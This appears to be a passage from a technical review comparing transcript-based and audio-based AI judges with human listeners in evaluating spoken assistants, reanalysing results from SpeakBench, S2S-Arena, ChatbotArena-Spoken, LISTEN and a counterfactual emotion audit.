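### The relabelling by Chandra and colleagues

S2S-Arena required annotators to pick a winner, and SpeakBench allowed ties but didn't distinguish between kinds of tie. Chandra and colleagues objected to both practices, so they had new annotators label 497 SpeakBench pairs and the 314 English pairs in S2S-Arena, specifying the type of each tie.

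The annotators gave separate verdicts on content, voice quality and delivery, followed by an overall verdict. For each verdict, they first decided whether each reply was acceptable:

- If only one reply was acceptable, it won.
- If neither was acceptable, the verdict was "both bad".
- If both were acceptable, the annotator compared them and chose a winner or "both good".

The instructions also said to name a winner only if there was a "clear and obvious difference". The results were:

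| Dataset and verdict | Both bad | One reply wins | Both good |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakBench: content | 86 | 293 | 118 |
| SpeakBench: voice quality | 71 | 282 | 144 |
| SpeakBench: delivery | 383 | 99 | 15 |
| SpeakBench: overall | 85 | 366 | 46 |
| S2S-Arena: content | 80 | 161 | 73 |
| S2S-Arena: voice quality | 14 | 138 | 162 |
| S2S-Arena: delivery | 173 | 91 | 50 |
| S2S-Arena: overall | 181 | 113 | 20 |

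Listeners rated delivery "both bad" in 77% of the SpeakBench pairs and 55% of the S2S-Arena pairs, so the assistants usually failed at what these datasets were designed to test.

Bad delivery seems to have been a minor fault in SpeakBench but close to disqualifying in S2S-Arena. At least 298 SpeakBench pairs had bad delivery on both sides but still got a better overall verdict than "both bad". In S2S-Arena, "both bad" was about as common overall as it was for delivery, and at least 48 pairs had a winner on content but no overall winner.

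The requests may explain some of this difference. A flat voice is worse when the user is upset than when the user has asked for a film-trailer voice. But a different student labelled each dataset alone, so the difference could also come from the two students' standards. If each student had also labelled a few dozen pairs from the other's dataset, the team could have told these explanations apart.

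### Whether the original labels overweight content

Chandra and colleagues say that the original labels "overweight textual content". Their evidence is that a transcript judge matched those labels at least as often as an audio judge did. The same result would occur if the labels reflected delivery but the audio judge was bad at detecting it. The two judges also had different prompts, and only the audio judge was told to call ties sparingly. This was a handicap on SpeakBench, where roughly 36% of the original labels were ties. The two kinds of judge still match the new labels about equally often, so by the same reasoning those labels would overweight content too.

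Comparing the old and new labels directly is a better test. If the original listeners had given too much weight to the words, annotators who considered delivery separately should often have picked the other reply. Chandra and colleagues report how often the two sets of labels agree, and from those percentages and the counts above it is possible to work out what changed:

| Original label and new label | SpeakBench | S2S-Arena |
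|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 258 | 105 |
| Opposite winners | 16 | 8 |
| Winner, then tie | about 40 | 201 |
| Tie, then winner | about 90 | – |
| Tie both times | 89 | – |

When neither the original label nor the new one is a tie, they match 94.2% of the time in SpeakBench and 92.9% in S2S-Arena. The relabelling changed many ties but reversed few preferences. This doesn't fit well with the claim that the original listeners mostly judged the words.

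But it doesn't rule the claim out. The reply with the better words may often have had the better voice too, in which case the weights wouldn't affect the winner. Delivery or voice quality may also have decided many of the roughly 90 SpeakBench pairs that went from a tie to a winner. Checking this would require the verdicts on individual pairs, because the totals don't show it.

Most of the new ties in S2S-Arena came from adding a tie option, and the separate questions about content, voice quality and delivery added few. Before asking those questions, Chandra and colleagues collected an overall verdict without mentioning the three aspects. That round had only 123 winners in 314 pairs, compared with 113 in the final labels. But in SpeakBench, the separate questions seem to have raised the number of winners from about 300 to 366. Perhaps considering each aspect in turn led the annotator to notice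 differences they had first overlooked.

### What a forced choice measures

According to Chandra and colleagues, forcing a choice between two bad replies creates a false preference. If so, two people who label the same pair should often disagree. Jiang and colleagues had two annotators label a tenth of the S2S-Arena pairs, and the annotators agreed on 83.7% of them, which corresponds to 36 of 43 pairs.

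Listeners agreed on 36 of the 43 doubly labelled pairs, which suggests that many of the forced choices were real preferences between two poor replies. If listeners had always agreed on pairs that have a winner in the new labels and chosen at random on the rest, expected agreement would be 68%, because new winners make up 36% of the English pairs and random choices would match on half of the remaining 64%. The chance of agreement on 36 or more pairs would then be less than 2%. This calculation assumes that the doubly labelled pairs resemble the English ones.

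Preferences between two bad replies can be useful for training. If two assistants both sound cheerful when answering the user whose father is in hospital, and one also speaks far too fast, neither reply is acceptable but the slower one is better. A forced choice records that difference, which a "both bad" label would discard, but it doesn't record that both replies need to improve. A developer who needs both facts could ask the annotator whether each reply is acceptable, and then ask for a preference regardless of the answers.

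### How often two listeners agree

To check the new labels, Chandra and colleagues collected a second, independent set of verdicts on a random sample from each dataset. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched and an estimate of kappa. The kappa estimate assumes that both ratings used each label as often as the full dataset does and that wins were split evenly between the two replies.

| Verdict | SpeakBench: agreement | SpeakBench: kappa | S2S-Arena: agreement | S2S-Arena: kappa |
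|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 76% | 0.68 | 73% | 0.64 |
| Voice quality | 60% | 0.46 | 48% | 0.19 |
| Delivery | 82% | 0.53 | 75% | 0.60 |
| Overall | 60% | 0.42 | 75% | 0.58 |

The agreement on delivery in SpeakBench is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that always answered "both bad" would match the main annotator on 77% of pairs. By kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, the two ratings agreed most on content. They agreed so little on voice quality in S2S-Arena that a judge's score on that verdict is almost meaningless.

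All these figures are rough. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 50 pairs from SpeakBench and 60 from S2S-Arena. With 50 pairs, a measured agreement of 60% could reflect a true rate between 46% and 72%.

A judge can score higher on SpeakBench than the human agreement rate, which is often treated as the highest score possible. A judge that matched the SpeakBench annotator's overall verdicts 65% of the time would do better than the second human rating did. It would be closer to one student's taste, but it wouldn't necessarily be better at judging what listeners in general prefer. To measure that, several people would need to label every pair, and the developer could then compare the judge with the majority or with the share of votes each reply received.

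### Preferences outside the benchmarks

Annotators judge answers to requests that researchers chose. In *Mind the Gap* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025), 484 paid participants in the United States instead asked for whatever they would expect a voice assistant to do. Each participant spoke a request, saw answers from two anonymous systems, and chose one or said they had no preference. The team collected 7,500 votes on six systems.

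Li and colleagues then tested whether the systems' scores on 20 existing speech benchmarks predicted these users' votes. The benchmarks covered skills such as recognizing emotion, accent and sarcasm, transcribing speech and answering spoken questions. None ranked the systems much like the users did. The highest Kendall correlation, which is based on how many pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings, was 0.33. For six systems, that means 10 of 15 pairs were in the same order, when chance would give 7 or 8. A regression that combined several benchmarks explained 30% of the variation in users' preferences. For text models, they cite correlations above 0.8 between popular benchmarks and users' votes.

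Six systems are too few to show that any particular benchmark is useless. Two benchmarks had a significant positive link to the votes. One tested guessing the speaker's age, and every system did worse than chance on it. The researchers suspect that this link reflects some systematic bias in the systems rather than skill. The other benchmark was a set of spoken questions that a model could answer from a transcript.

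In a sample of 100 user requests, half asked for information, 17 for advice and 10 for help with a task, while 16 were casual chat. Most could be understood from the words alone, which helps explain why users' favourite system was a cascade of Whisper and a small Llama 3 model, ahead of GPT-4o. This suggests that losing the sound of the user's voice does little harm for many everyday requests. However, people paid to try an unfamiliar system may not speak to it as they would when upset.

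Participants in *Mind the Gap* read the answers on a screen, so their votes, like those in ChatbotArena-Spoken, do not measure how a reply sounds. The most common reason they gave for their choices was the level of detail, mentioned in 31% of a sample of explanations. Cho and colleagues' listeners more often complained of too much information. A developer who trained a voice assistant on the *Mind the Gap* votes might therefore make its replies too long.

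### Ratings of a whole conversation

*Evaluating Speech-to-Text × LLM × Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (Allbert, Yazdani and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 5,000 job interviews conducted by a cascaded voice system from the company micro1. Candidates, who had heard the assistant speak, could rate the experience from one to five stars after 20 to 30 minutes of conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separately scored the transcripts for conversational quality, technical quality and the accuracy of the system's assessment of the candidate.

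Most of the judge's scores had a correlation below 0.11 with the star ratings. A score with a correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in ratings. Allbert and colleagues suggest that candidates may care about things the judge misses, such as empathy and a natural voice. The transcripts would have hidden some of these, especially because the team corrected the grammar and removed filler words before the judge read them.

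But the averages for the five versions of the system look quite different:

| Recognizer, language model and synthesizer | Conversational quality (judge) | Accuracy (judge) | Candidates' stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, GPT-4.1, Cartesia | 8.78 | 8.12 | 4.53 |
| Google, GPT-4.1, OpenAI | 8.53 | 7.88 | 4.41 |
| Whisper, Groq2, OpenAI | 8.36 | 8.08 | 4.30 |
| Whisper, GPT-4o, OpenAI | 8.35 | 8.15 | 4.29 |
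| Google, GPT-4o, OpenAI | 8.32 | 8.01 | 4.29 |

Average conversational quality ranks the versions in almost the same order as the average star rating, and the correlation between the two averages is above 0.99. Personal differences cancel out over many candidates, much as random errors do in a ranking of systems. The match could be partly luck, since there are only five versions and three are nearly tied. Accuracy scores don't follow the star ratings closely, since the version with the lowest accuracy has the second-highest rating.

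The first two rows also show why these averages need caution. Those versions differ only in the synthesizer. The judge couldn't hear the voices, yet gave the Cartesia version a significantly higher score for conversational quality. Candidates may have talked more freely to a voice they liked, which would have improved the transcripts. But the company used the versions at different times, so the candidates or other parts of the system may also have changed.

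A star rating is also a poor substitute for a preference label. Each candidate met only one version, and a low rating could be due to a long delay, an awkward question or a bad day. Candidates also chose whether to leave a rating, so those with strong feelings may be overrepresented. So the low correlation doesn't measure how often the transcript judge would pick the wrong one of two replies. To measure that, the company could play listeners two versions of the same interview turn and ask which they prefer.

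## Transcript judges and audio judges compared with human listeners

Audio judges often agree with human listeners no better than transcript judges do, even though a recording contains the words as well as the sound. The most informative tests give the same model recordings in one run and transcripts in the other, so a gap between the scores can't be explained by one model being more capable. Chandra and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o this way, and Manakul and colleagues tested GPT-4o-Audio and three versions of Gemini Flash. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer audio judges may do better.

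### Overall verdicts on SpeakBench and S2S-Arena

Chandra and colleagues compared both judges with the original labels and with new labels of their own, which split ties into "both good" and "both bad". The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Labels | Guessing | Transcript judge | Audio judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakBench, original | 33.3% | 59.8% (55.8–64.6) | 51.4% (47.6–56.6) |
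| S2S-Arena, original | 50.0% | 78.8% (74.7–82.4) | 78.6% (75.0–81.9) |
| SpeakBench, new | 25.0% | 62.7% (58.2–67.0) | 61.1% (56.7–65.4) |
| S2S-Arena, new | 25.0% | 45.9% (40.4–51.3) | 47.5% (42.4–52.7) |

The two judges' scores differ sizeably only on the original SpeakBench labels, probably in part because the audio judge was told to call ties sparingly. For the new labels, both judges had the same main instructions, and their scores are practically equal. The transcript judge was right on about 8 more of the 497 SpeakBench pairs, and the audio judge on about 5 more of the 314 S2S-Arena pairs, differences that could easily be due to chance.

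Both judges scored far lower on the new S2S-Arena labels than on the original ones, mainly because the new annotator marked 58% of the pairs "both bad". A judge that always answered "both bad" would have scored higher than either. When the annotator named a winner, the transcript judge chose the same one 84.1% of the time and the audio judge 86.7%. But when the annotator called both replies bad, the transcript judge still named a winner 73.5% of the time and the audio judge 70.7%.

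The prompt may have contributed to this. It told the judges to answer "both bad" if two replies were "equally bad", but Chandra and colleagues define the label as two unacceptable replies, even if one is worse. A judge that followed the prompt literally would name a winner whenever one bad reply was clearly better than the other.

Those choices can still be useful as preference labels. The original S2S-Arena annotators had to pick a winner every time, and the transcript judge matched them on about 247 of the 314 pairs. Only 113 pairs have a winner in the new labels. Even if the judge got all of those right, it must also have matched the original choice on at least 134 of the other 201 pairs, or about two-thirds. Coin tosses would match on about half. Either judge therefore gives a developer some information about which of two poor replies is better, but much less about whether a reply is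 good enough.

### Verdicts on content, voice quality and delivery

The judges also gave separate verdicts on content, voice quality and delivery. Chandra and colleagues repeated the SpeakBench test with GPT-4o instead of Gemini. The last column shows the accuracy of a judge that always gives the most common label, assuming that wins are split evenly between the first and second reply.

| SpeakBench verdict | Gemini: transcript | Gemini: audio | GPT-4o: transcript | GPT-4o: audio | Same label every time |
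|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 60.4% | 62.5% | 58.8% | 51.4% | 29% |
| Voice quality | 39.8% | 45.6% | 32.1% | 39.1% | 29% |
| Delivery | 29.8% | 21.4% | 29.8% | 17.2% | 77% |
| Overall | 62.7% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 53.4% | 37% |

In the delivery row, the transcript judge scored higher than the audio judge, which fell below the 25% expected from guessing among four labels. The annotator had marked delivery "both bad" in 383 of the 497 pairs, so this score mostly measures how often a judge rejects both replies. Gemini's audio judge gave about 106 correct verdicts on delivery. Even if all of them were on "both bad" pairs, it rejected both replies in only 28% of the pairs where the annotator did. The same calculation gives at most 39% for the transcript judge.

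The transcript judge may therefore have scored higher just because it was harsher, so its score isn't evidence that it inferred delivery from the words. The audio judge's low score likewise doesn't prove that it couldn't tell good delivery from bad. A better test would use only the 99 SpeakBench pairs in which the annotator preferred one reply's delivery, and count how often each judge picked that reply.

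Voice quality is the only aspect on which recordings helped both models, by 5.8 points for Gemini and 7.0 for GPT-4o. But on S2S-Arena, Gemini scored 55.1% on voice quality from transcripts and 52.5% from audio. These scores are weak evidence either way, because always answering "both good" would have scored 52% and people agreed poorly with each other on voice quality. The audio judge was about two points ahead on the other two aspects of S2S-Arena, scoring 58.9% against 57.0% on content and 37.7% against 35.4% on delivery.

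GPT-4o's accuracy on content fell by 7.4 points when it received audio, and its overall accuracy fell by 7.2, which is probably too much to be chance. An audio judge has to work out the words before it can assess them, and GPT-4o may have made mistakes at that stage. Gemini showed no such loss, so an audio judge's score depends a good deal on the model. A developer can't assume that a model that judges text well will judge recordings equally well.

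### Why the recordings helped so little

Content may simply decide most preferences. On SpeakBench, the method used to combine the three verdicts makes this almost automatic, because a winner on content becomes the overall winner, and delivery and voice quality only break ties. Gemini was about equally accurate on content with either input, so its overall scores were bound to be close. (A majority vote among the three verdicts gives lower scores but leaves the same judge ahead on each dataset.)

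Content can't explain the result on S2S-Arena, though. The annotator there seldom accepted a reply with bad delivery, and the human verdicts on the three aspects accurately predicted the overall labels in a simple statistical model. A judge that assessed delivery as the annotator did should therefore have been well ahead, but the audio judge led by only 1.6 points.

The new labels did not give the audio judge a clear lead, so Chandra and colleagues' explanation that the original labels gave too little weight to delivery doesn't fit well either. On SpeakBench, the audio judge went from 8.4 points behind to 1.6 behind, but its prompt had also changed. On S2S-Arena, it went from 0.2 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

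The remaining possibility is that the audio judge assessed delivery poorly, either because it didn't detect differences accurately or because it scored too leniently. Manakul and colleagues provide some evidence for the first explanation. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o-Audio identified the faster of two recordings only 46.9% of the time, compared with 77.8% for people and 50% for guessing. It picked the more natural of two synthesized voices 70.5% of the time, almost the same as people's 71.0%. This fits the SpeakBench results, in which recordings improved the verdicts on voice quality but not on delivery.

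Poor assessment of delivery seems the most likely explanation for the S2S-Arena result, while much of the near-tie on SpeakBench arises because content weighs heavily in the judgments. Readers can't tell from the published totals whether a judge misheard the replies or was too lenient. This matters to developers because a stricter prompt might correct leniency but would not help a judge that can't detect differences in the audio.

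### Judging the same content as text and as audio

ChatbotArena-Spoken is a better dataset for isolating content because its votes came from people who read the replies. Manakul and colleagues tested the four models on about 7,800 of its pairs, using the synthesized speech, the original text and the Whisper-base transcripts. Guessing would give an accuracy of 33%.

| Model | Original text | Audio | Whisper-base transcript |
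|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.8% | 55.0% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 56.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.3% | 55.6% | 53.0% |

The models scored 0.2 to 1.7 points lower with audio than with text, and about 4 points lower with Whisper-base transcripts than with text. All four therefore judged content better from audio than from transcripts, by 2.6 to 4.2 points, and with this many pairs those gaps are too large to be chance.

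Manakul and colleagues are more cautious, describing the difference as significant only for Gemini 1.5 and 2.5. They don't specify which measure they tested, but that pattern fits the rankings of systems better than the accuracy on pairs. The Spearman correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's system rankings and people's was 0.973 from audio and 0.920 from transcripts, while GPT-4o-Audio's was 0.973 and 0.974. GPT-4o-Audio's individual verdicts were less accurate from transcripts, but its ranking of the systems was no worse.

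Every model was most accurate when judging from the original text, which shows roughly what a transcript judge could achieve with a perfect recognizer. Even allowing for the influence of formatting on the votes, this suggests that the audio judges led here because the recognizer was weak, not because the sound contained anything useful. Chandra and colleagues used the much larger Whisper-large-v3, and in their tests transcripts were only about 2 points behind audio on content with Gemini, and 7 points ahead with GPT-4o.

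Manakul and colleagues also tested two open models, but report results only for text and audio, not for transcripts. Typhoon2-Audio scored 44.4% with text and 42.9% with audio. Qwen2-Audio scored 34.9% and 32.9%, about the same as guessing. When the models had to speak their verdicts instead of writing them, accuracy fell to 10.0% for Typhoon2-Audio and 6.0% for Qwen2-Audio. These scores are far below chance, probably because the models often failed to give a usable verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 56.3% with spoken verdicts.

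### Audio judges' rankings of whole systems

Manakul and colleagues' main results compare the judges' rankings with people's. They used a random 1,000 pairs from ChatbotArena-Spoken, and on SpeakBench they ranked thirteen assistants. They tested each judge once with only a prompt and once with four labelled examples. When they gave examples, they joined the example recordings into one long file and did the same with the recordings to be judged, because the models compared sounds better within one file than across several. The table shows the Spearman correlations.

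| Judge | ChatbotArena-Spoken | SpeakBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.902 | 0.731 |
| GPT-4o-Audio with examples | 0.931 | 0.775 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.805 | 0.846 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with examples | 0.877 | 0.857 |

On the full 7,800 pairs, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini both reached 0.973 at ranking systems without examples. Their lower figures in the ChatbotArena-Spoken column, and GPT-4o-Audio's lead over Gemini there, apparently came mostly from using too few pairs. Some of the improvement from adding examples may be noise for the same reason.

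SpeakBench has only 508 human judgments, so its correlations are even less precise. With thirteen systems, a correlation of 0.731 means a typical system was nearly three places away from its position in the human ranking, and 0.846 means about two places. Gemini's rise from 0.846 to 0.857 with examples could come from one or two swaps between neighbouring systems.

The systems were also fairly easy to rank, since their human win rates ranged from 11.9% for Moshi to 80.3% for GPT-4o-Audio. A transcript judge might have done quite well too, but Manakul and colleagues did not run one on SpeakBench, so we can't tell from the figures of 0.731 and 0.846 whether listening to the replies improved the ranking.

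SpeakBench's results suggest that a transcript judge would have ranked some systems wrongly. The benchmark includes versions of GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash whose names suggest that a recognizer transcribed the speech and a separate synthesizer voiced the reply. In these versions, GPT-4o-Audio's win rate with human listeners was 67.3% rather than 80.3%, and Gemini's was 56.6% rather than 75.7%. If the synthesizer read out much the same words, most of the drop came from the voice, and a transcript judge would have rated the two versions of each model about equally.

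### Ratings of speaking style

SpeakBench and S2S-Arena cover both what replies say and how they sound. Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) focused on how replies sound in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*. They used GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge speech from four models: GPT-4o-audio itself, the smaller GPT-4o-mini-audio, Step-Audio and Qwen-2.5-Omni.

In one task, each model had to say 20 sentences in a prescribed style. For example, one sentence had to be said sarcastically, with a drawn-out "Oh", stress on "exactly" and a pause before the last two words. In the other task, each model played both characters in 20 short scenes, such as a couple parting because one has to join the army, and had to work out the appropriate style for itself.

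Four native English speakers rated the speech in each task from 1 to 5, following nearly the same instructions the judges received. Each judge rated every recording five times, and Chiang and colleagues combined the five scores. The table shows the average Pearson correlation between two raters.

| Raters | Prescribed style | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.596 | 0.253 |
| A person and GPT-4o-audio | 0.355 | 0.305 |
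| A person and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.640 | 0.319 |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that Gemini agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The figures support that, but the role-play result is weaker than it sounds. The listeners barely agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.253), so that level is not difficult to match. With 20 scenes per model, the gap between 0.253 and 0.319 could also easily be chance.

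We can estimate the best score a judge could get by assuming that each listener's rating combines an opinion all listeners share with an independent personal error. If two listeners correlate at *r*, a judge whose ratings matched the shared opinion exactly would correlate with each listener at √*r*. For role-play, listeners correlated at 0.253, so the maximum is √0.253, or about 0.50. Gemini reached 0.319, and dividing that by √0.253 gives an estimated correlation of 0.63 between Gemini and the shared opinion.

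One listener's scores would correlate with the shared opinion at 0.50, the average of two listeners' scores at about 0.63, and the average of all four at 0.76. On this estimate, Gemini's combined score matched the shared opinion about as well as the average of two listeners' scores. That could be useful to a developer who can't afford a panel, but the judge isn't a replacement for one. If the listeners disagreed because of carelessness rather than differences in taste, the panel itself would be a poor standard.

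Correlation also doesn't show how generous the judges were. People gave Step-Audio's role-plays an average of 2.28 for style, while Gemini gave them 3.26 and GPT-4o-audio 3.87. Gemini's role-play averages were 0.6 to 1.0 points above people's for every model and for recordings of human actors. GPT-4o-audio was even more generous when the raters had to decide whether a dialogue sounded like real people, accepting 96% of the dialogues by GPT-4o-mini-audio, while people accepted 43%. This resembles the reluctance to reject both replies in the tests by Chandra and colleagues.

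Gemini scored less generously when the style was prescribed. Its average scores were within about 0.7 points of people's, and slightly lower for one model. A list of specific requirements probably leaves a judge less room to be lenient than a question about what sounds natural. Both judges, like people, ranked GPT-4o-audio first at this task, but they ranked GPT-4o-mini-audio last, while people ranked it second. People's average scores for the bottom three models were close together, so those models are hard to rank.

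The scores also depend on which words are spoken. In the task with prescribed styles, speech that added or left out words had to get a 1, whatever its tone. A speech recognizer could catch many of these cases, including those in which Step-Audio and Qwen-2.5-Omni read the word "sigh" aloud instead of sighing. Such failures must have been common, because people's ratings of Qwen-2.5-Omni averaged 2.15 with a standard deviation of 1.31. If all the ratings had been between 2 and 5, the standard deviation could not have exceeded 0.65 with that average.

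The role-play scale likewise reserved 1 and 2 for dialogues that failed at the task or had poor wording. A transcript judge could therefore have achieved some of the correlation in both tasks, but Chiang and colleagues did not test one. They also scored recordings one at a time, partly because even people find it hard to choose between two equally bad ones. Some of the correlation will have come from large differences between models, and detecting those is of little help in choosing between two similar replies from the same assistant.

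### When each kind of judge does better

An audio judge agrees with listeners more often than a transcript judge if it gains more from the sound than it loses on the words. The earlier formula for expected agreement, in which *q* is the share of pairs that content decides, shows where the balance lies. Let *a*ₜ and *a*ₛ be the accuracy of the transcript judge and the audio judge on those pairs, and *d* the audio judge's accuracy on the rest, where the transcript judge guesses. The audio judge is better overall if

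*d* > 0.5 + *q*(*a*ₜ − *a*ₛ) / (1 − *q*)

The table shows how accurate the audio judge has to be on pairs where the sound decides which reply is better. A loss of about 1 point on content is similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash's result on ChatbotArena-Spoken, and a loss of 7 points is similar to GPT-4o's result on SpeakBench.

| Accuracy lost on content | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
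| 1 point | 54% | 51% | 50.4% |
| 7 points | 78% | 57% | 53% |

For ordinary questions, where content decides most preferences, a model like GPT-4o would need 78% accuracy on the remaining pairs to be worth using. With a basic prompt, it scored 70.5% on naturalness and 46.9% on speed, so a developer would get better labels from transcripts at lower cost. A model that loses only a point on content needs much less listening skill to be worth using, particularly if the replies differ in voice quality.

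With a weak recognizer, Whisper-base, the transcript judges were 2.6 to 4.2 points less accurate on content than the audio judges, which makes *a*ₜ − *a*ₛ negative. The audio judge would then be more accurate overall even if it only guessed on the other pairs. Upgrading the recognizer might remove that advantage at a lower cost than switching to an audio judge.

Audio judges have the clearest advantage when the model is good and the developer can state exactly how a reply should sound, as in the task with prescribed styles. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but GPT-4o-audio did not. Training a judge on speech preferences may also help, since SageLM was far more accurate than a transcript judge on real replies. If both replies have the same words, *q* is 0, and any audio judge that is right more than half the time will produce better labels than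 a transcript judge.

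## Whether audio judges use what they hear

An audio judge can label delivery better than a transcript judge only if the way a reply sounds affects its verdicts, and receiving a recording doesn't guarantee that. An audio model has to work out the words to understand a reply. It can then judge those words much as a text model would, in which case its verdict rests on the same information as a transcript judge's.

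Most audio models start as text-only language models, which developers then train further on pairs of recordings and text (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*). There is a real risk that the finished model still relies mainly on words. Audio models are also good at recovering words from poor recordings. When Manakul and colleagues added noise almost as loud as the speech and asked GPT-4o-Audio to compare the content of replies, between 73% and 93% of its verdicts stayed the same, depending on the type of verdict.

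### Emotion in the words and in the sound

LISTEN, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests whether models can recognize a speaker's emotion, a simpler task than judging replies. The clips average 3.5 seconds, and the model picks from a list of five to ten emotions. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average of the five audio models tested.

| Type of clip | Transcript only | Recording only | Both | Most common emotion every time |
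|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, varied tone | – | 34.9% | 41.7% | 16.9% |
| Words and tone agree | 38.8% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| Sarcasm | – | 36.9% | 42.6% | 39.0% |
| Laughs and sighs, no words | – | 15.7% | – | 32.6% |

When words and tone agreed, adding the recording to the transcript raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. On laughs and sighs, which contain no words, Gemini did little better than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

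Chen and colleagues' conclusion that audio models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen" seems too strong for the clips with neutral words. A sentence such as "It's eleven o'clock" doesn't reveal the speaker's mood, yet Gemini identified the mood correctly about twice as often as a model that always gave the most common answer. Qwen2.5-Omni did almost as well from the recording alone, at 34.0%, but fell to 19.8% when it also received the transcript. The recording was the same both times, so the transcript seems to have outweighed a cue in the recording that the model could partly use.

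Unclear acting may also explain some of the low scores. In a different collection of emotional speech, Miller and colleagues found that human actors often failed to make the intended emotion clear.

### The counterfactual audit

A judge has to choose the reply that suits an emotion, but it doesn't have to name the emotion exactly. Miller and colleagues test whether judges can do this with what they call a counterfactual audit, which uses the paired items described earlier. A judge that uses only the words scores 50% on these items.

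The simpler task has 189 sentences. A speech synthesizer spoke each one twice, with contrasting emotions such as anger and sadness, or surprise and no emotion. For each version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a reply that had to suit the emotion without naming it.

The harder task uses the 500 paired conversations, which have about ten turns each. In one pair, a user asks for a cheap seafood restaurant and the assistant can't find any. Several turns later, the user asks whether a guest house has clean bathrooms and gets a mixed answer. In one version, the user sounds flustered once the restaurant search fails, so the assistant should apologise for the failed search. In the other, the user stays cheerful until the answer about the bathrooms, so the assistant should apologise for that instead.

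Miller and colleagues used both tasks in two formats:

- **One context.** The judge receives one version of the user's speech and two replies, and picks the better reply.
- **Matching.** The judge receives both versions and both replies, and decides which reply belongs to which version.

Guessing scores 50% in either format. Preference labelling uses the one-context format, because a real user says something only once. The matching format tests whether the judge can detect the difference at all when given both versions.

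Some prompts also included an instruction. For single sentences, it told the judge to focus only on tone of voice, not words. For conversations, it said that the user's emotion changes at some point and told the judge to consider when and why. The table shows four of the eleven models tested.

| Task and judge | One context | One context, with instruction | Matching | Matching, with instruction |
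|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences: Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2% | 65.3% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Sentences: Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 58.7% | 79.4% | 83.1% |
| Sentences: GPT-4o | 54.2% | 53.8% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Sentences: Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.0% | 47.1% | 51.7% | 54.1% |
| Conversations: Gemini 3 Pro | 48.7% | 51.6% | 55.0% | 66.4% |
| Conversations: Gemini 3 Flash | 50.3% | 53.0% | 53.6% | 79.4% |
| Conversations: GPT-4o | 50.3% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 51.6% |
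| Conversations: Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.3% | 51.1% | 47.1% | 48.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro usually matched the sentences to the right replies, but with one context and no instruction it did barely better than a coin toss. On conversations, no model scored above 54.5% with one context.

The annotators mentioned earlier, who also had one context and the instruction, scored 88–92% on the conversations, far higher than any model. On single sentences, they scored between 62% and 100%, and the weakest did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro. The lowest scores came from non-native speakers of English.

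For preference labels, 55.2% is probably a better guide to Gemini 3 Pro than 65.3%, because a judge that has to assess content can't follow an instruction to ignore the words. The model scored 58.4% when told to focus on tone of voice but not to ignore the words. By the formula in the previous section, if content decides 80% of preferences, an audio judge that loses one point on content needs 54% accuracy on the remaining pairs, which Gemini 3 Pro would only just reach at 55.2%.

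### Why matching is easier

A judge may prefer one reply whatever the user's tone. That preference can decide the verdict in the one-context format, but it cancels out in matching. Suppose a judge gives these scores out of 10 to two replies, one written for an angry user and the other for a sad one:

| | Reply for anger | Reply for sadness |
|---|---|---|
| User sounds angry | 7 | 3 |
| User sounds sad | 6 | 4 |

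Each reply scores higher with the tone it fits. But when the judge gets one context at a time, it picks the reply for anger both times and scores 50%. In the matching format, the correct pairing gets 7 + 4 = 11 points and the wrong one gets 6 + 3 = 9, so the judge is right.

Miller and colleagues checked whether some replies were simply better than others and concluded that the pairs were balanced, but their figures leave some room for doubt. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the wording of the replies on a five-point scale, the two replies in a pair typically differed by one point on relevance and one on naturalness. If the judges had similar preferences, a weak response to tone would often not have changed their verdicts.

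The same thing could happen with ordinary preference labels. Two sampled replies nearly always differ in wording, so a judge that responds only slightly to tone will choose based on wording unless the replies are very close.

### Recognizing the emotion and choosing the reply

A wrong verdict can have several causes. The judge may mistake the emotion, or it may recognize the emotion but not know which reply suits it. Miller and colleagues therefore gave each model two extra tests, which they call probes:

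- **Perception.** The model receives the user's speech and the names of two emotions, and picks the one that fits.
- **Response mapping.** The model receives a transcript labelled with the correct emotion, and picks the better reply. There is no audio.

They also ran the task in two steps. The model first named the emotion from the audio, then chose a reply using a transcript labelled with that emotion, even if it was wrong. The table gives results for single sentences when the model was told to focus only on tone. The last column shows the one-context format, in which the model judged the audio directly.

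| Model | Perception | Response mapping | Two steps | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.5% | 96.6% | 74.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 94.3% | 78.4% | 60.1% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.3% | 80.7% | 64.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 92.6% | 56.1% | 53.8% |

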